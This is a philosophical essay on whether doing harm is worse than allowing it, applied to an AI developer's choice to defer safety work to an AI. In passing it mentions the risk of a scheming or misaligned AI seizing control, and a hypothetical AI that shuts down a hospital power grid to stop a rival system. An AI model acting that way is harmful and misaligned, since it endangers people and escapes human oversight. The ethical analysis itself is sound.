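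If the company withholds deference and stops building, all ten points come from other people's systems, so the weighted risk is 10 and the company should withhold. If it withholds deference but keeps building, and six of the ten points come from its own successors, the weighted risk is 2 × 6 + 4 = 16, the same as for deferring, and the distinction gives it no reason to prefer either choice. If eight of the ten come from its successors, the weighted risk is 2 × 8 + 2 = 18, and the extra weight on doing harm becomes a reason to defer.

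## Whether doing harm is morally worse than allowing it

Counting the harm one does twice as heavily as the harm one allows makes sense only if something about doing harm warrants the extra weight. Defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing think something does. They hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, which is a narrower claim than that doing harm is worse. A danger to oneself, or a benefit to other people, can be a good enough reason to let somebody die but not to kill him. Critics agree that most killers behave worse than most people who fail to save a life. They attribute this to other factors, such as the killers' motives and how easily they could have held back, and think no difference remains once these are equal.

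### Foot's two rescues

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot describes a rescue party hurrying by jeep to save five people from the tide. In the first story, the party hears of one person in danger somewhere else and drives on without helping him. In the second, that person is trapped on the narrow road to the sea, in no danger except from the jeep, and the party can reach the five in time only by driving over him. In both stories, one person dies if the party drives on and five die if it doesn't. Most people think the party may drive on in the first story but must stop in the second.

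The same contrast appears in medicine. A doctor may share a scarce drug among five patients instead of giving it all to one who needs the whole supply, but she may not cut up one patient for organs that would save five. Foot thinks the contrast holds even when nobody wants the death. For example, a factory may not make a life-saving substance by a process whose fumes will kill a bystander.

Foot explains these verdicts by distinguishing rights to be left alone from rights to goods or services. Special circumstances can override either kind, but it usually takes more to override the first. Driving over the man on the road violates his right to be left alone. Leaving him to some other disaster violates at most a right to help, which the need of the five overrides. This leaves the main question open. Woollard objects in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* that people already believe doing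 harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and that calling one kind of right stronger mostly restates this belief.

The tram case complicates the rescue stories. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and someone can switch it to a track where it will kill one. Most people think he may, although he would be killing one person to save five. Foot answers that he diverts an existing deadly sequence rather than starting a new one. Similarly, one may divert a flood to where fewer people will drown, but may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more. Frances Kamm's version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has five people on each track. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, it would not matter whether anyone switched the tram, yet it seems clear that nobody may. So doing harm seems harder to justify than allowing it even in the original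 case, where saving five lives at the loss of one is enough to justify it.

### The argument from what belongs to a person

Quinn tries to explain why rights against harm are stronger than rights to be saved by asking what would follow if they weren't. He first supposes that rights to be saved are stronger. Then one ought to kill two people if that were the only way to save one. But killing the two would put them in danger, giving them rights to be saved that together would outweigh the one person's. Quinn concludes that this ranking is incoherent, though Alan Strudler and David Wasserman dispute this step.

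If the two kinds of right were equally strong, others could kill the man on the road whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose. When he stood to lose more, they would have to spare him, but only because of the balance of losses. His own wishes would never decide the matter. Quinn says his body would then seem "to belong to the human community". For a person's body to be his own, his say over it must sometimes override the greater needs of others, and Quinn thinks only a stronger right against harm can secure that.

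Frances Howard-Snyder found a gap in this argument. People would also get some say over their bodies if rights concerning the upper half of the body always defeated rights concerning the lower half. That rule would be absurd, but nothing Quinn says shows why the line should fall between doing and allowing instead. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to close the gap with an argument that has four premises:

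1. A thing belongs to someone only if her needs and wishes count for more than other people's in deciding what happens to it.
2. This takes two protections. Other people may not affect the thing without her consent, and she need not put it at their service whenever they need it.
3. A constraint against doing harm provides the first protection, and a permission to allow harm provides the second.
4. Our bodies, at least, belong to us.

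If all four claims are true, so is some version of the doctrine of doing and allowing. Someone who rejects the doctrine has to say that nothing really belongs to us, not even our own bodies.

Ownership in real life allows more exceptions than the first premise may suggest. A council may dig up a garden to reach the pipes, and the garden still belongs to its owner. Woollard answers that the protections can have limited exceptions if there are good reasons for them. But she rules out protection that disappears when the stakes rise, because if Bob could kill Victor to save his own life, Victor's body would not really belong to Victor.

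A rival idea of belonging, which Woollard calls "belonging*", challenges the second premise by treating doing and allowing alike. Under it, other people must neither harm my body nor let it come to harm. Woollard points out that I would owe them the same, so I could not use my body for my own purposes while anyone needed it more. She thinks this would undermine agency, since people act with their bodies. Her reply works well against a duty to give up a kidney or a career, but does little against a duty to throw a rope, which takes a moment and leaves my body as much mine as before. Woollard accepts duties of this kind, and says that a car still belongs to its owner if she must use it to take a heart attack victim to hospital. Her argument therefore gives people a strong permission to allow harm when they would lose a great deal by preventing it, and hardly any when they would lose almost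 nothing.

Woollard's third premise depends on her own account of the distinction, in which ownership helps to determine what counts as doing harm. If Bob drives a car out of the path of a boulder that then hits Victor, he merely allows harm if the car is his own, but does harm if it is Victor's. A critic could call this circular, because Woollard builds ownership into the idea of doing harm and then concludes that a ban on doing harm protects ownership. This circularity is not a problem as long as people can tell what belongs to whom before they know what counts as doing harm, as they usually can with bodies and cars. But where people disagree about who has a claim to something, they will also disagree about who did harm, and her argument cannot be used to settle either dispute.

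A critic of the doctrine is most likely to reject or weaken the fourth premise. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, can say that people should normally control their own bodies because life goes better that way, but that this control can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. Woollard thinks this would recognise ownership in name only. She admits that her defence is conditional and that a full theory must still explain why our bodies belong to us. Critics can consistently reject the premise, but they are then committed to a conclusion that most people would find very hard to accept.

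### The drowned cousin

Rachels (1975) argues in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. He was criticizing a rule of medical ethics, endorsed by the American Medical Association, that let doctors withhold treatment from a dying patient but forbade them to give a lethal injection, even when the injection would spare the patient days of agony.

Rachels compares two men who differ, he says, only in that one kills and the other lets die. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones would gain in the same way from his own cousin's death and enters the bathroom with the same plan, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push him under if necessary. If letting die were less bad in itself, Jones could plead that he only let the boy die.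 Rachels thinks this plea has no weight. He suggests that killing seems worse because most killings people hear about are murders for gain, while most cases of letting die they hear about involve humane doctors.

A few philosophers deny that the two men are morally alike. Kamm thinks that if killing one of them would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Scott Hill argues that the comparison is unfair because only Jones had the option of letting the boy die. But most people struggle to see any moral difference between Smith and Jones, and the doctrine could be true even if there is none.

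Foot accepts that Jones is as bad as Smith. Charity and the special care that adults owe to children gave Jones a duty to pull the boy out, and nothing overrode it. Breaking that duty can be as bad as breaking the duty not to kill, even though the duty to rescue is more easily overridden in other circumstances. Quinn uses a case about privacy to make the related point that how hard conduct is to justify is a separate question from how bad it is without justification. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen for entering a house without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by anybody else.

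Shelly Kagan, who rejects the doctrine, identified another mistake in Rachels's inference and named it the additive fallacy. Rachels goes from "the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter here" to "it doesn't matter in itself". That follows only if each morally relevant factor adds a fixed amount to how good or bad an act is, and so makes a difference in every matched pair. But in other pairs the distinction does seem to matter. In Woollard's overview, a mountain rescuer is driving two badly injured people to hospital. If a boulder is rolling towards Charlie and the two would die if she stopped to free him, she may drive on. If the boulder is blocking the road, she may not push it down on to Charlie to get through. Rachels's method would prove from this pair that the distinction matters and from the cousins that it doesn't, so the method cannot be sound.

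Kagan asks why moral factors should add up rather than, say, multiply. A bill is price times quantity, so raising the price makes no difference to someone who buys nothing. The doctrine could work similarly. If doing harm requires a stronger justification than allowing it, the difference appears only when the person has some justification, as the rescuer does with her two patients. Smith and Jones have only greed, which wouldn't justify either doing or allowing harm. Richard Trammell compared such cases to tasting two wines after mixing both with green persimmon juice. Nobody could tell them apart, but the wines might still be different.

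This undermines Rachels's proof but does not prove the doctrine. Woollard concedes in her overview that the boulder cases show only that people treat the distinction as morally important, not that they are right to.

### Bennett's and Kagan's challenge

Bennett distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by asking whether most of the things a person could have done would have led to the harm. He calls this difference "obviously" without moral significance, and it is hard to see why the number of harmless alternatives should matter. He thinks people value the distinction because it tends to go along with how difficult the harm is to avoid, which does matter. Not pushing someone into a river is normally easy, while pulling someone out can be dangerous. If both were equally difficult, with everything else the same, Bennett would see no moral difference between pushing someone in and failing to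 pull them out.

He also considers whether it matters that a harm would have happened even if the person had been unable to act, for example because they were asleep. This may influence people, but he finds no moral difference here either, because someone who could have prevented the harm still chose not to.

Woollard doubts that Bennett's first distinction is as empty as he says. She thinks a requirement to stop a boulder is a real loss of freedom because it makes a person use their body in a particular way, perhaps at a particular second, while a requirement not to push one leaves them free to do almost anything else. Bennett could answer that this loss should count directly as one of the burdens of helping, without a separate doctrine. The loss is also tiny when helping means pressing one button, so on this ground alone, doing harm would be much worse than allowing it when rescue is demanding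 but barely worse when rescue is easy.

Kagan's general challenge is to find a definition of doing harm that sorts cases as people do and also picks out something worth caring about. Some definitions fail the first test. One is that a person does harm if the harm would not have happened had that person never existed. Suppose a king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne, so by this definition the king killed him, though he plainly only let him die. Another definition is that a person does harm if the harm would not have happened had that person reacted differently. Someone who watches Maude drown could have saved her, so he would count as doing harm, as would anyone who allows harm they could have prevented.

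Critics conclude from such failures that no definition will pass both tests. The failures don't prove this, because the next definition might succeed, and Woollard claims that hers does. Rejecting the doctrine also has implications that are hard to accept. Foot points out that without it, murdering someone for the price of a winter coat would be no worse than buying the coat with money one had meant to give to famine relief. To treat the two alike, people would have to condemn the purchase far more severely than they do, or the murder far less.

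### Whether omission bias explains the intuitions away

If the belief that doing harm is worse comes from omission bias, its popularity may be no evidence that it is true. Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong have argued along these lines from research on framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different words. The argument has three steps:

1. People's intuitions about doing and allowing respond to how much causation they see and to how somebody describes or presents the case.
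2. These features have no moral importance.
3. An intuition that responds to features with no moral importance is weak evidence of a moral difference.

So the intuitions behind the doctrine should count for little.

Most of Spranca and colleagues' subjects who judged John more harshly for recommending the salad dressing said that he had played a larger causal role, which supports the first step. Framing can also reverse people's choices. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first plan would save 200 people and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% preferred the first. Another group read about the same plans, but was told that 400 people would die under the first and that the second had a two-thirds chance of losing everyone. Only 22% of that group preferred the first.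 Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people give more weight to a loss than to a gain they fail to get. Killing takes a life from someone, while failing to save can look like withholding a gain, so the doctrine may appeal to people for the same reason.

Philosophical training does not seem to protect people from such effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and comparison groups moral scenarios in different orders, including some about actions and omissions. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's, and also influenced which general moral principles they later endorsed. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they found order and framing effects among philosophers on the tram problem and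 a version of the disease problem. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues were no less susceptible, and making people pause to reflect did not reduce the effects.

Framing and order effects are a problem for anyone who bases the doctrine on a careful comparison of cases, but they don't show that framing produces the difference between doing and allowing harm. In the disease problem, people choose between two treatment plans, and neither involves killing. Kamm describes a driver taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes reaches the town. He can arrive in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. All six have a life to lose, so the preference for avoiding losses can't favour the one over the five, yet killing him still seems wrong. Order effects show that judgements are unstable, but people could still see some difference between doing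 and allowing harm in either order.

Causation could explain much more of the pattern, but it is far from obvious that causation has no moral importance. People may see more causation in acts than in omissions because acts involve more of it. On many philosophical theories they don't, since a gardener who fails to water the plants also causes their deaths. Ben Bronner replies that "cause" also has a narrower sense that covers only doing. But he identifies this sense using the distinction between doing and allowing, so it can't independently support the doctrine. The psychology is also complicated, because Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people's moral view of some conduct affects whether they describe it as doing or allowing. Some people may therefore call an act a cause because they already condemn it, which would weaken the case that causation explains or justifies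 the condemnation.

The argument's second step is therefore doubtful. Everyone agrees that order and wording are morally irrelevant, but they don't seem to explain most of the difference people see between doing and allowing harm. Perceived causation may explain more of it, but the dispute is about whether causation is morally irrelevant. Calling the pattern a bias assumes that acts and omissions are morally equal in these cases, and someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it has no reason to grant that.

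Some judgements could still be biased even if the doctrine is true. John had no justification for making Lendl ill or for letting him become ill, so he resembles Smith and Jones more than the rescue party. On Quinn's version of the doctrine, his silence may be just as bad as his recommendation. That version doesn't support the subjects who judged his silence less harshly, although a version on which doing harm is worse even when nothing justifies it might.

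Defenders can also appeal to arguments that don't consist of cases. Quinn and Woollard start from what it takes for a person's body to be their own. Samuel Scheffler starts from responsibility, and argues that people who hold themselves to moral requirements must already attach special importance to what they do, compared with what they merely allow. These arguments still draw on intuition. Woollard uses cases such as the two cars to work out what counts as doing harm, and omission bias could partly explain the conviction that other people may not use one's body for the greater good. But the experiments did not test that conviction, so the psychological evidence would have to be extended a long way to discredit it.

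### How much extra weight

The doctrine remains a reasonable view after these objections, though reasonable people also reject it. The act–omission weight k can express it if k compares harm done with harm allowed. A k above 1 is then defensible, but the arguments don't establish how far above 1 it should be. Someone who refuses to drive over one man to save five acts as though k were more than 5. Someone who switches the tram from five people to one acts as though k were at most 5, and if he would not switch it from five people to another five, he also acts as though k were more than 1. Many people give all three answers, so no single k fits their judgments. Kagan's objection to adding up factors also counts against a fixed k, because the weight may depend on other features of the case.

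A large k is also hard to believe in itself. McMahan imagines a choice between killing one person to save two and allowing the two to die. Someone who refuses to kill must think that how they act on one occasion matters more than all the additional life that will be lost. Quinn could answer that the refusal respects a right and does not assign a value to conduct. But Woollard's version of the doctrine makes doing harm "significantly" harder to justify, and she expects strong enough reasons to override it.

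The arguments also don't excuse anyone from counting the harm they allow. Foot, who defends the doctrine, says that people often have a strict duty to prevent harm, and that withholding help can be a gross failure of charity even when nobody has a right to it. In most of the cases that support the doctrine, a person who lets somebody die has a serious reason, such as saving five other people or themselves. Someone who lets a person die without such a reason is closer to Jones, who stands by while his cousin drowns in the bath.

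If people deciding whether to defer to an AI reject the doctrine that doing harm is worse than allowing it, they should count a catastrophe the AI causes the same as an equal one it would have prevented, so two options with a 10% risk each are tied. If they accept the doctrine, they have a reason to prefer the option under which they would do less of the harm themselves. That may mean not deferring, or deferring if most of the danger would otherwise come from their own future systems. In either case, they have to count the people a trustworthy AI would have saved. Even defenders of the doctrine should be careful with their immediate feeling that deferring is worse. Handing safety to an AI is an unusual and poorly described case, and Camilla Colombo, who thinks the distinction is a useful rule of thumb for responsibility, considers it less reliable in such cases.

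## How the distinction applies to risks that everyone bears

In the cases that philosophers use to defend the doctrine of doing and allowing, the harm is certain and one person suffers it for the sake of others. If the rescue party drives over the man on the road, he dies and the five people threatened by the tide live. Deferring to an AI differs on both points. Nobody knows whether the AI will cause a catastrophe, and if it does, the victims will include the people whom the developer wanted to protect. Those people also face a risk if the developer doesn't defer. Anyone who believes in a constraint on doing harm therefore has to explain how it applies to a chance of harm, and whether it weakens when the people who might be harmed are also the people who might benefit.

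### Forbidding harm that might not happen

Some moral theories hold that one must never kill an innocent person, whatever the consequences. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, test these theories with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody watching knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If he is, he is a murderer, and shooting him protects his victims. If he has no idea of the danger, he is innocent, and these theories forbid shooting him.

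If the ban applies whenever there is any chance that the skier is innocent, nobody may shoot him, however strong the evidence against him. By the same rule, nobody may drive a car, because any journey might kill a pedestrian. If the ban applies only when his innocence is certain, it hardly ever applies, since people are almost never completely certain. The obvious compromise is a cut-off below which people may ignore the chance of killing an innocent person. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that absolutist theories can give enough guidance about risk if people ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty.

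Smith and Jackson object that a cut-off gives contradictory advice when risks add up. Suppose the cut-off is a 5% chance of innocence, and two skiers on different slopes are each about to kill ten people. Each has a 4% chance of being innocent, so one may shoot each skier considered separately. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so one may not shoot both.

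A probability cut-off also takes no account of how many people might die. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine a button that gives you a modest benefit but has a chance, just below the cut-off, of killing one person. You are about to press it when you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. Surely you should think again, but the cut-off still lets you press the button.

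A weighted constraint avoids both problems. It multiplies the act–omission weight k by the chance that the person is innocent. With a weight of 20, shooting a skier who is certainly innocent counts as 20 deaths against the 10 it prevents, so one may not shoot. If the chance of innocence is 4%, it counts as 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 deaths against 10, so one may. For both skiers together the figures are 1.6 against 20, so one may shoot both. MacAskill and Mogensen use a more general version of this method, from the philosopher Seth Lazar. It ranks outcomes by how strongly a person's moral reasons favour them, including reasons about who did what, and then weights each outcome by its probability.

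Under this approach the ban is no longer absolute. With a weight of 20, for example, someone may kill one innocent person to save 21. Some defenders of constraints also reject starting from a ranking of outcomes. But an absolute ban cannot help a developer choose between deferring to an AI and building the next system under human judgement, because either course might cause a catastrophe and the ban would forbid both. Exempting small chances would not help, because a 10% chance of catastrophe is not small.

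Judging options by the probabilities of their outcomes can favour one that is certain not to be the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes an example by Frank Jackson. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which. She should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the others would work better. Partial deference has a similar appeal because it may avoid the worst results of both full deference and withholding deference.

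Someone who imposes a risk can also offset it by reducing another risk. Suppose a factory's smoke gives every villager an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying, and the owner cleans the village well, which lowers every villager's risk by the same amount. Each villager is then as safe as before the factory opened. If the owner had cleaned a well in another village instead, the expected number of deaths would be the same, but the people living beside the factory could complain that they were put at risk for the benefit of strangers. Even when the owner cleans the local well, the smoke may kill one villager while the clean water saves her neighbour. Offsetting therefore answers a complaint about the risk a person faced better than a complaint about the harm she suffered.

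A company that builds a dangerous system and then defers to a protective AI to reduce the risk is offsetting in this way. It endangers and protects the same people, so their chances have not worsened overall, provided the AI removes as much risk as the company added. The company could also have avoided adding the risk.

### When the people at risk are also the people protected

The man on the road dies so that other people can live, and he gains nothing. By contrast, a patient who agrees to an operation accepts its risk to escape the risk of his illness. If he dies during the operation, the surgeon may have killed him, but she can justify operating because it was his best chance when he chose it. Philosophers call this kind of justification ex ante, because it rests on the chances each person faces before anybody knows the outcome.

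Quinn and Woollard defend the constraint against doing harm on the ground that a person's body is his own. This defence has less force in surgery, because a surgeon who operates for the patient's own good does not use the patient's body to benefit others. The patient's ownership of his body still gives him a right to refuse the operation, but it does much less to show that harm from the operation should count for more than harm from the illness.

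Vaccinating one's own child is like surgery, since the same child faces the risks of the vaccine and the disease, though the parent has to consent for the child. Yet the students in Ritov and Baron's experiments were as reluctant to vaccinate their own child as to support a compulsory programme. The doctrine does less to justify their reluctance about their own child, because no child would die for another's sake, so that reluctance looks more like a bias.

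Improving everyone's chances may not be enough to justify doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a case, adapted from Frances Kamm, in which a community considers buying an ambulance with an AI on board. If someone is in the way and stopping would lead to more deaths than it would prevent, the AI makes it impossible to stop. Everyone has the same chance of needing the ambulance and the same chance of walking in front of it, so buying it improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the community to run it, for the same reason that it is wrong for the rescue party to drive over the man on the road.

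One reply, based on the work of Johann Frick, is that the AI stands in for a human driver and must therefore follow the same constraints. The counterargument is that running the ambulance would be just as wrong if the community wanted it only because it was more efficient, or if the law already required every vehicle to drive itself, so that the AI was not replacing anyone.

An untrustworthy AI killing everyone is not much like the ambulance running somebody over, because nobody would be left who gained from the gamble. When the ambulance hits the pedestrian, one person dies and the patients inside gain, although they all had the same chances beforehand. The ambulance case is closer to what a trustworthy AI might do after taking over safety work. To stop a rival's system, for example, it might shut down a power grid that hospitals depend on, and the patients who died would be in the pedestrian's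 position. Defenders of the doctrine could therefore accept deference and still insist that the AI obey a constraint on doing harm, even if this limited the protection it could give.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease who will die without it. He thinks this fits better than critics' frequent comparison with Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe. He points out that 170,000 people already die each day, and that superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

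His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, and asks which gives people now alive the longer life expectancy. Without it, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

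(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the same formula would set the limit at 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The model also treats every year of life as equally valuable, although, as Bostrom says, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once.

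In Bostrom's later models, a delay allows time for safety work. Suppose this work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 10%, waiting a year lowers it by one percentage point, but about 2.5% of people alive would die during that year, so it is better to launch at once. If the risk starts at 50%, his formula gives a wait of about nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. Allowing for risk aversion lengthens the delay, while a better quality of life afterwards shortens it. Bostrom suggests reaching the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

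However, nobody has asked the patient for consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also thinks Bostrom's models ignore what people actually want. He expects that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse for the chance of living to 1,000. A surgeon who operated because she had calculated that the patient ought to want it would be overruling him for his own good.

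Consent is hard to apply to decisions that affect everyone. Häggström (2025) acknowledges in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that giving each person a veto would block any large project, while a majority vote would expose some people to risks they had not accepted. He accepts democratic consent, and in his reply to Bostrom he asks for at least a solid majority of the world's population. But people have not consented to the risks of withholding deference either, particularly if the company goes on building more powerful systems. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without waiting for permission, and a developer with very little time might claim to be in the same position. However, the people affected by the developer's decision are able to give or refuse consent, and it could have asked them earlier.

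Old and young people also have different amounts to gain and lose. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Suppose again that superintelligence would add 20 years to each life. Someone with 10 years left would gain on average from launching at any risk below 67%, but someone with 70 years left would gain only at a risk below 22%. At a risk of 50%, the younger person would lose on average while the older one gained, and could complain, a little like the man on the road, of being endangered for somebody else's benefit. This conflict nearly disappears if everyone who survives can expect 1,400 years, since the limits are then 99% and 95%.

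Bostrom also notes that the risk in his formula could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill a tenth of all people would then count the same as one with a 10% chance of killing everyone. If nobody knew beforehand who would be in that tenth, each person would face the same chance of dying in both cases. But the survivors of the first launch would benefit from an act that killed the others, as the patients in the ambulance benefit from the pedestrian's death.

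The models also leave out people who have not yet been born. This surprised Häggström because Bostrom is known for work on the importance of future generations. Including them could reverse the result. Häggström cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If each of them would live 70 years, and humanity would survive without superintelligence, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to roughly 1 in 64,000. Both assumptions are open to doubt, and many people deny that someone who never exists has lost anything. Häggström thinks it is unnecessary to argue about the distant future when AI may soon kill people who are alive now.

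Bostrom considers whether and when to launch superintelligence, and his 97% does not carry over to decisions about deferring to an AI on safety work. It comes from comparing a launch with never having superintelligence, but a company that does not defer to an AI may still build superintelligence under human judgement. In the example with a 10% risk on each side, both choices risk an equally bad catastrophe, so if they also offer the same benefits, the break-even risk of deferring is 10%.

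The comparison with a patient carries over, because a developer that refuses to defer is still at risk. The reasoning about delay also carries over, so waiting to defer is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of deferring by more than the danger that builds up in the meantime. Future people matter less in this decision than in the decision to launch, since they lose equally from human extinction whichever choice leads to it. They would matter more if one kind of catastrophe were more permanent than the other. For example, survivors might rebuild after a war or a pandemic that a trustworthy AI could have prevented, but might never recover from losing control to a misaligned AI. In that case, counting future people would favour not deferring.

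### Effects that nobody can foresee

Most of the effects of any decision are impossible to predict, and in their "paralysis argument", MacAskill and Mogensen claim that this is a serious problem for the doctrine of doing and allowing. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg. They estimate that an act that changes the timing of 700,000 people's days, even slightly, has probably changed who is born. A single drive may not directly affect that many people, but it has a significant chance of changing who is born. The people born as a result will cause some fatal accidents, prevent others, and affect who is born after them. Eventually, a trip to buy milk could lead to thousands of deaths and prevent thousands of others.

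The driver has no reason to expect more deaths than lives saved. These unknown effects cancel out for someone who weighs harms and benefits equally, but not for someone who thinks that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to being paid a dollar to roll a pair of magic dice that will either save a life or kill someone. On the usual views about doing harm, you shouldn't roll. Driving is the same gamble with more lives, and the benefit of the trip is tiny by comparison. If you stayed still, similar harms might happen, but you would only be allowing them, so on these views you should do as little as possible.

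One could resist this conclusion by giving extra weight to doing good oneself, to balance the extra weight on doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this with a case about one vial of medicine. You can use it to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five people whom you cannot reach. You should obviously let the other person have it, so saving a life yourself cannot count for much more than letting someone else save one.

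MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion that people should sit still is absurd, and that defenders of the doctrine have to give something up to avoid it. James Lenman replies that effects nobody could foresee don't bear on whether an act is right. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that this reply needs a boundary between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects, and that a cut-off in probability fails, as the example of the button that might kill a million people shows.

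Another reply is that you don't do harm if it comes about through other people's free choices. They answer with the example of an arms dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator. Even if the dictator would buy the weapons elsewhere, the dealer takes an active part in the killing. They also consider Woollard's view that you do harm only if substantial facts link your act to the harm at every step, a condition that a long and complicated chain might not meet. In their counterexample, a magician invites you to press a button on a box containing millions of unknown mechanisms, and tells you that someone in the front row will end up dead if you do. If you press it, you have killed that person, though nobody can say how the box works. An AI whose workings nobody understands is in some ways like that box, so a company could hardly excuse itself by saying that it could not trace how its AI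 caused a catastrophe.

One reply is that people who would not exist but for your drive may have no grounds to complain about it, but MacAskill and Mogensen think that for a long time afterwards many of the victims would have existed anyway. Another is that sitting still can sometimes be a way of doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone, for example, you will suffocate her unless you move. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't sure what makes this case special, so they are not fully confident that their argument favours stillness.

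A more promising reply is that the drive doesn't worsen anybody's chances, as far as anyone can tell, and improves the driver's. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply because the ambulance also improves everyone's chances and still seems wrong. But the people who buy the ambulance know that it will sometimes run over one person to save others. The driver has no such plan and can't identify anyone who is more likely to die. A defender of the doctrine can reasonably treat the two cases differently, but must then give up the view that a chance of doing harm always weighs more than an equal chance of preventing it.

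MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution, which is to aim one's actions at improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. Such actions may be justified despite their unknown effects because their purpose is important enough. This would leave people almost no room to spend their lives on anything else, which MacAskill and Mogensen are willing to accept. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, is more optimistic about the doctrine and concludes that it is well suited to guiding action in the real world, including decisions with long-term effects.

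If the paralysis argument were sound, it would count against deferring to an AI, but also against nearly everything a company does while it refuses to defer, such as training models, selling products and hiring staff. Even closing the company would have unknown effects. MacAskill and Mogensen make a similar point about someone who wants to hide in a bomb shelter but must first buy it, travel there and stock it. A safety committee therefore can't consistently reject deference because of harms that nobody has imagined and then approve the next training run without considering the same kind of harm. Aiming at the long-term future doesn't settle the choice either, since a developer could defer or refuse to defer in order to prevent extinction.

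Researchers have described the risk of a scheming AI in detail, and a developer can try to estimate it, so it is not one of these unforeseeable effects. A developer that deferred without considering this risk would not have the same excuse as the driver on the way to the supermarket.

### When everyone's life is at stake

Many people who accept a constraint on doing harm think it can be overridden when enough is at stake. They might say that it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save five others, but permissible to kill one to save a million. Threshold deontology is the view that moral constraints hold until the harm at stake passes some very high level, beyond which a person may do whatever leads to the least harm.

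A 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which would pass almost any threshold for setting aside the constraint against doing harm. If the total harm at stake is what matters, the constraint no longer rules out deferring to an AI. But it also no longer rules out withholding deference and building a successor that the developer doesn't understand, because just as much is at stake. The developer may then choose the course with the lower risk, but if each carries a 10% risk, neither is lower. The size of the stakes therefore can't show whether the developer should defer.

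The threshold could instead apply to how much more harm an act prevents than it causes. Killing one person to save a million would easily pass. With equal risks, deferring prevents no more harm than it causes, so the constraint still favours whichever course involves doing less of the harm. But a small difference in risk would be enough to pass the threshold, since deferring at a 9% risk instead of 10% would reduce expected deaths by 80 million. On this version, the constraint matters only when the two risks are almost equal, and nobody can estimate them to within one percentage point. Someone who wants the constraint to have more influence could require an act to prevent several times as much harm as it causes, however many people are involved. That requirement would be a weight like k rather than a fixed threshold.

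Häggström treats the size of the stakes as a reason for restraint. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. He compares this to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which had not been released when Häggström wrote. Altman could do more good than the taxi driver, but he would risk billions of lives without a reliable estimate of the risk and without asking the people at risk.

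The taxi's passengers are safe if they wait for the bridge to come down. The comparison therefore works well against a developer that defers to an AI to release products sooner, but less well against one that defers because it expects waiting to be just as dangerous. We can only tell which case applies if we know how dangerous waiting is, and a developer that wants to go ahead has an incentive to exaggerate that danger.

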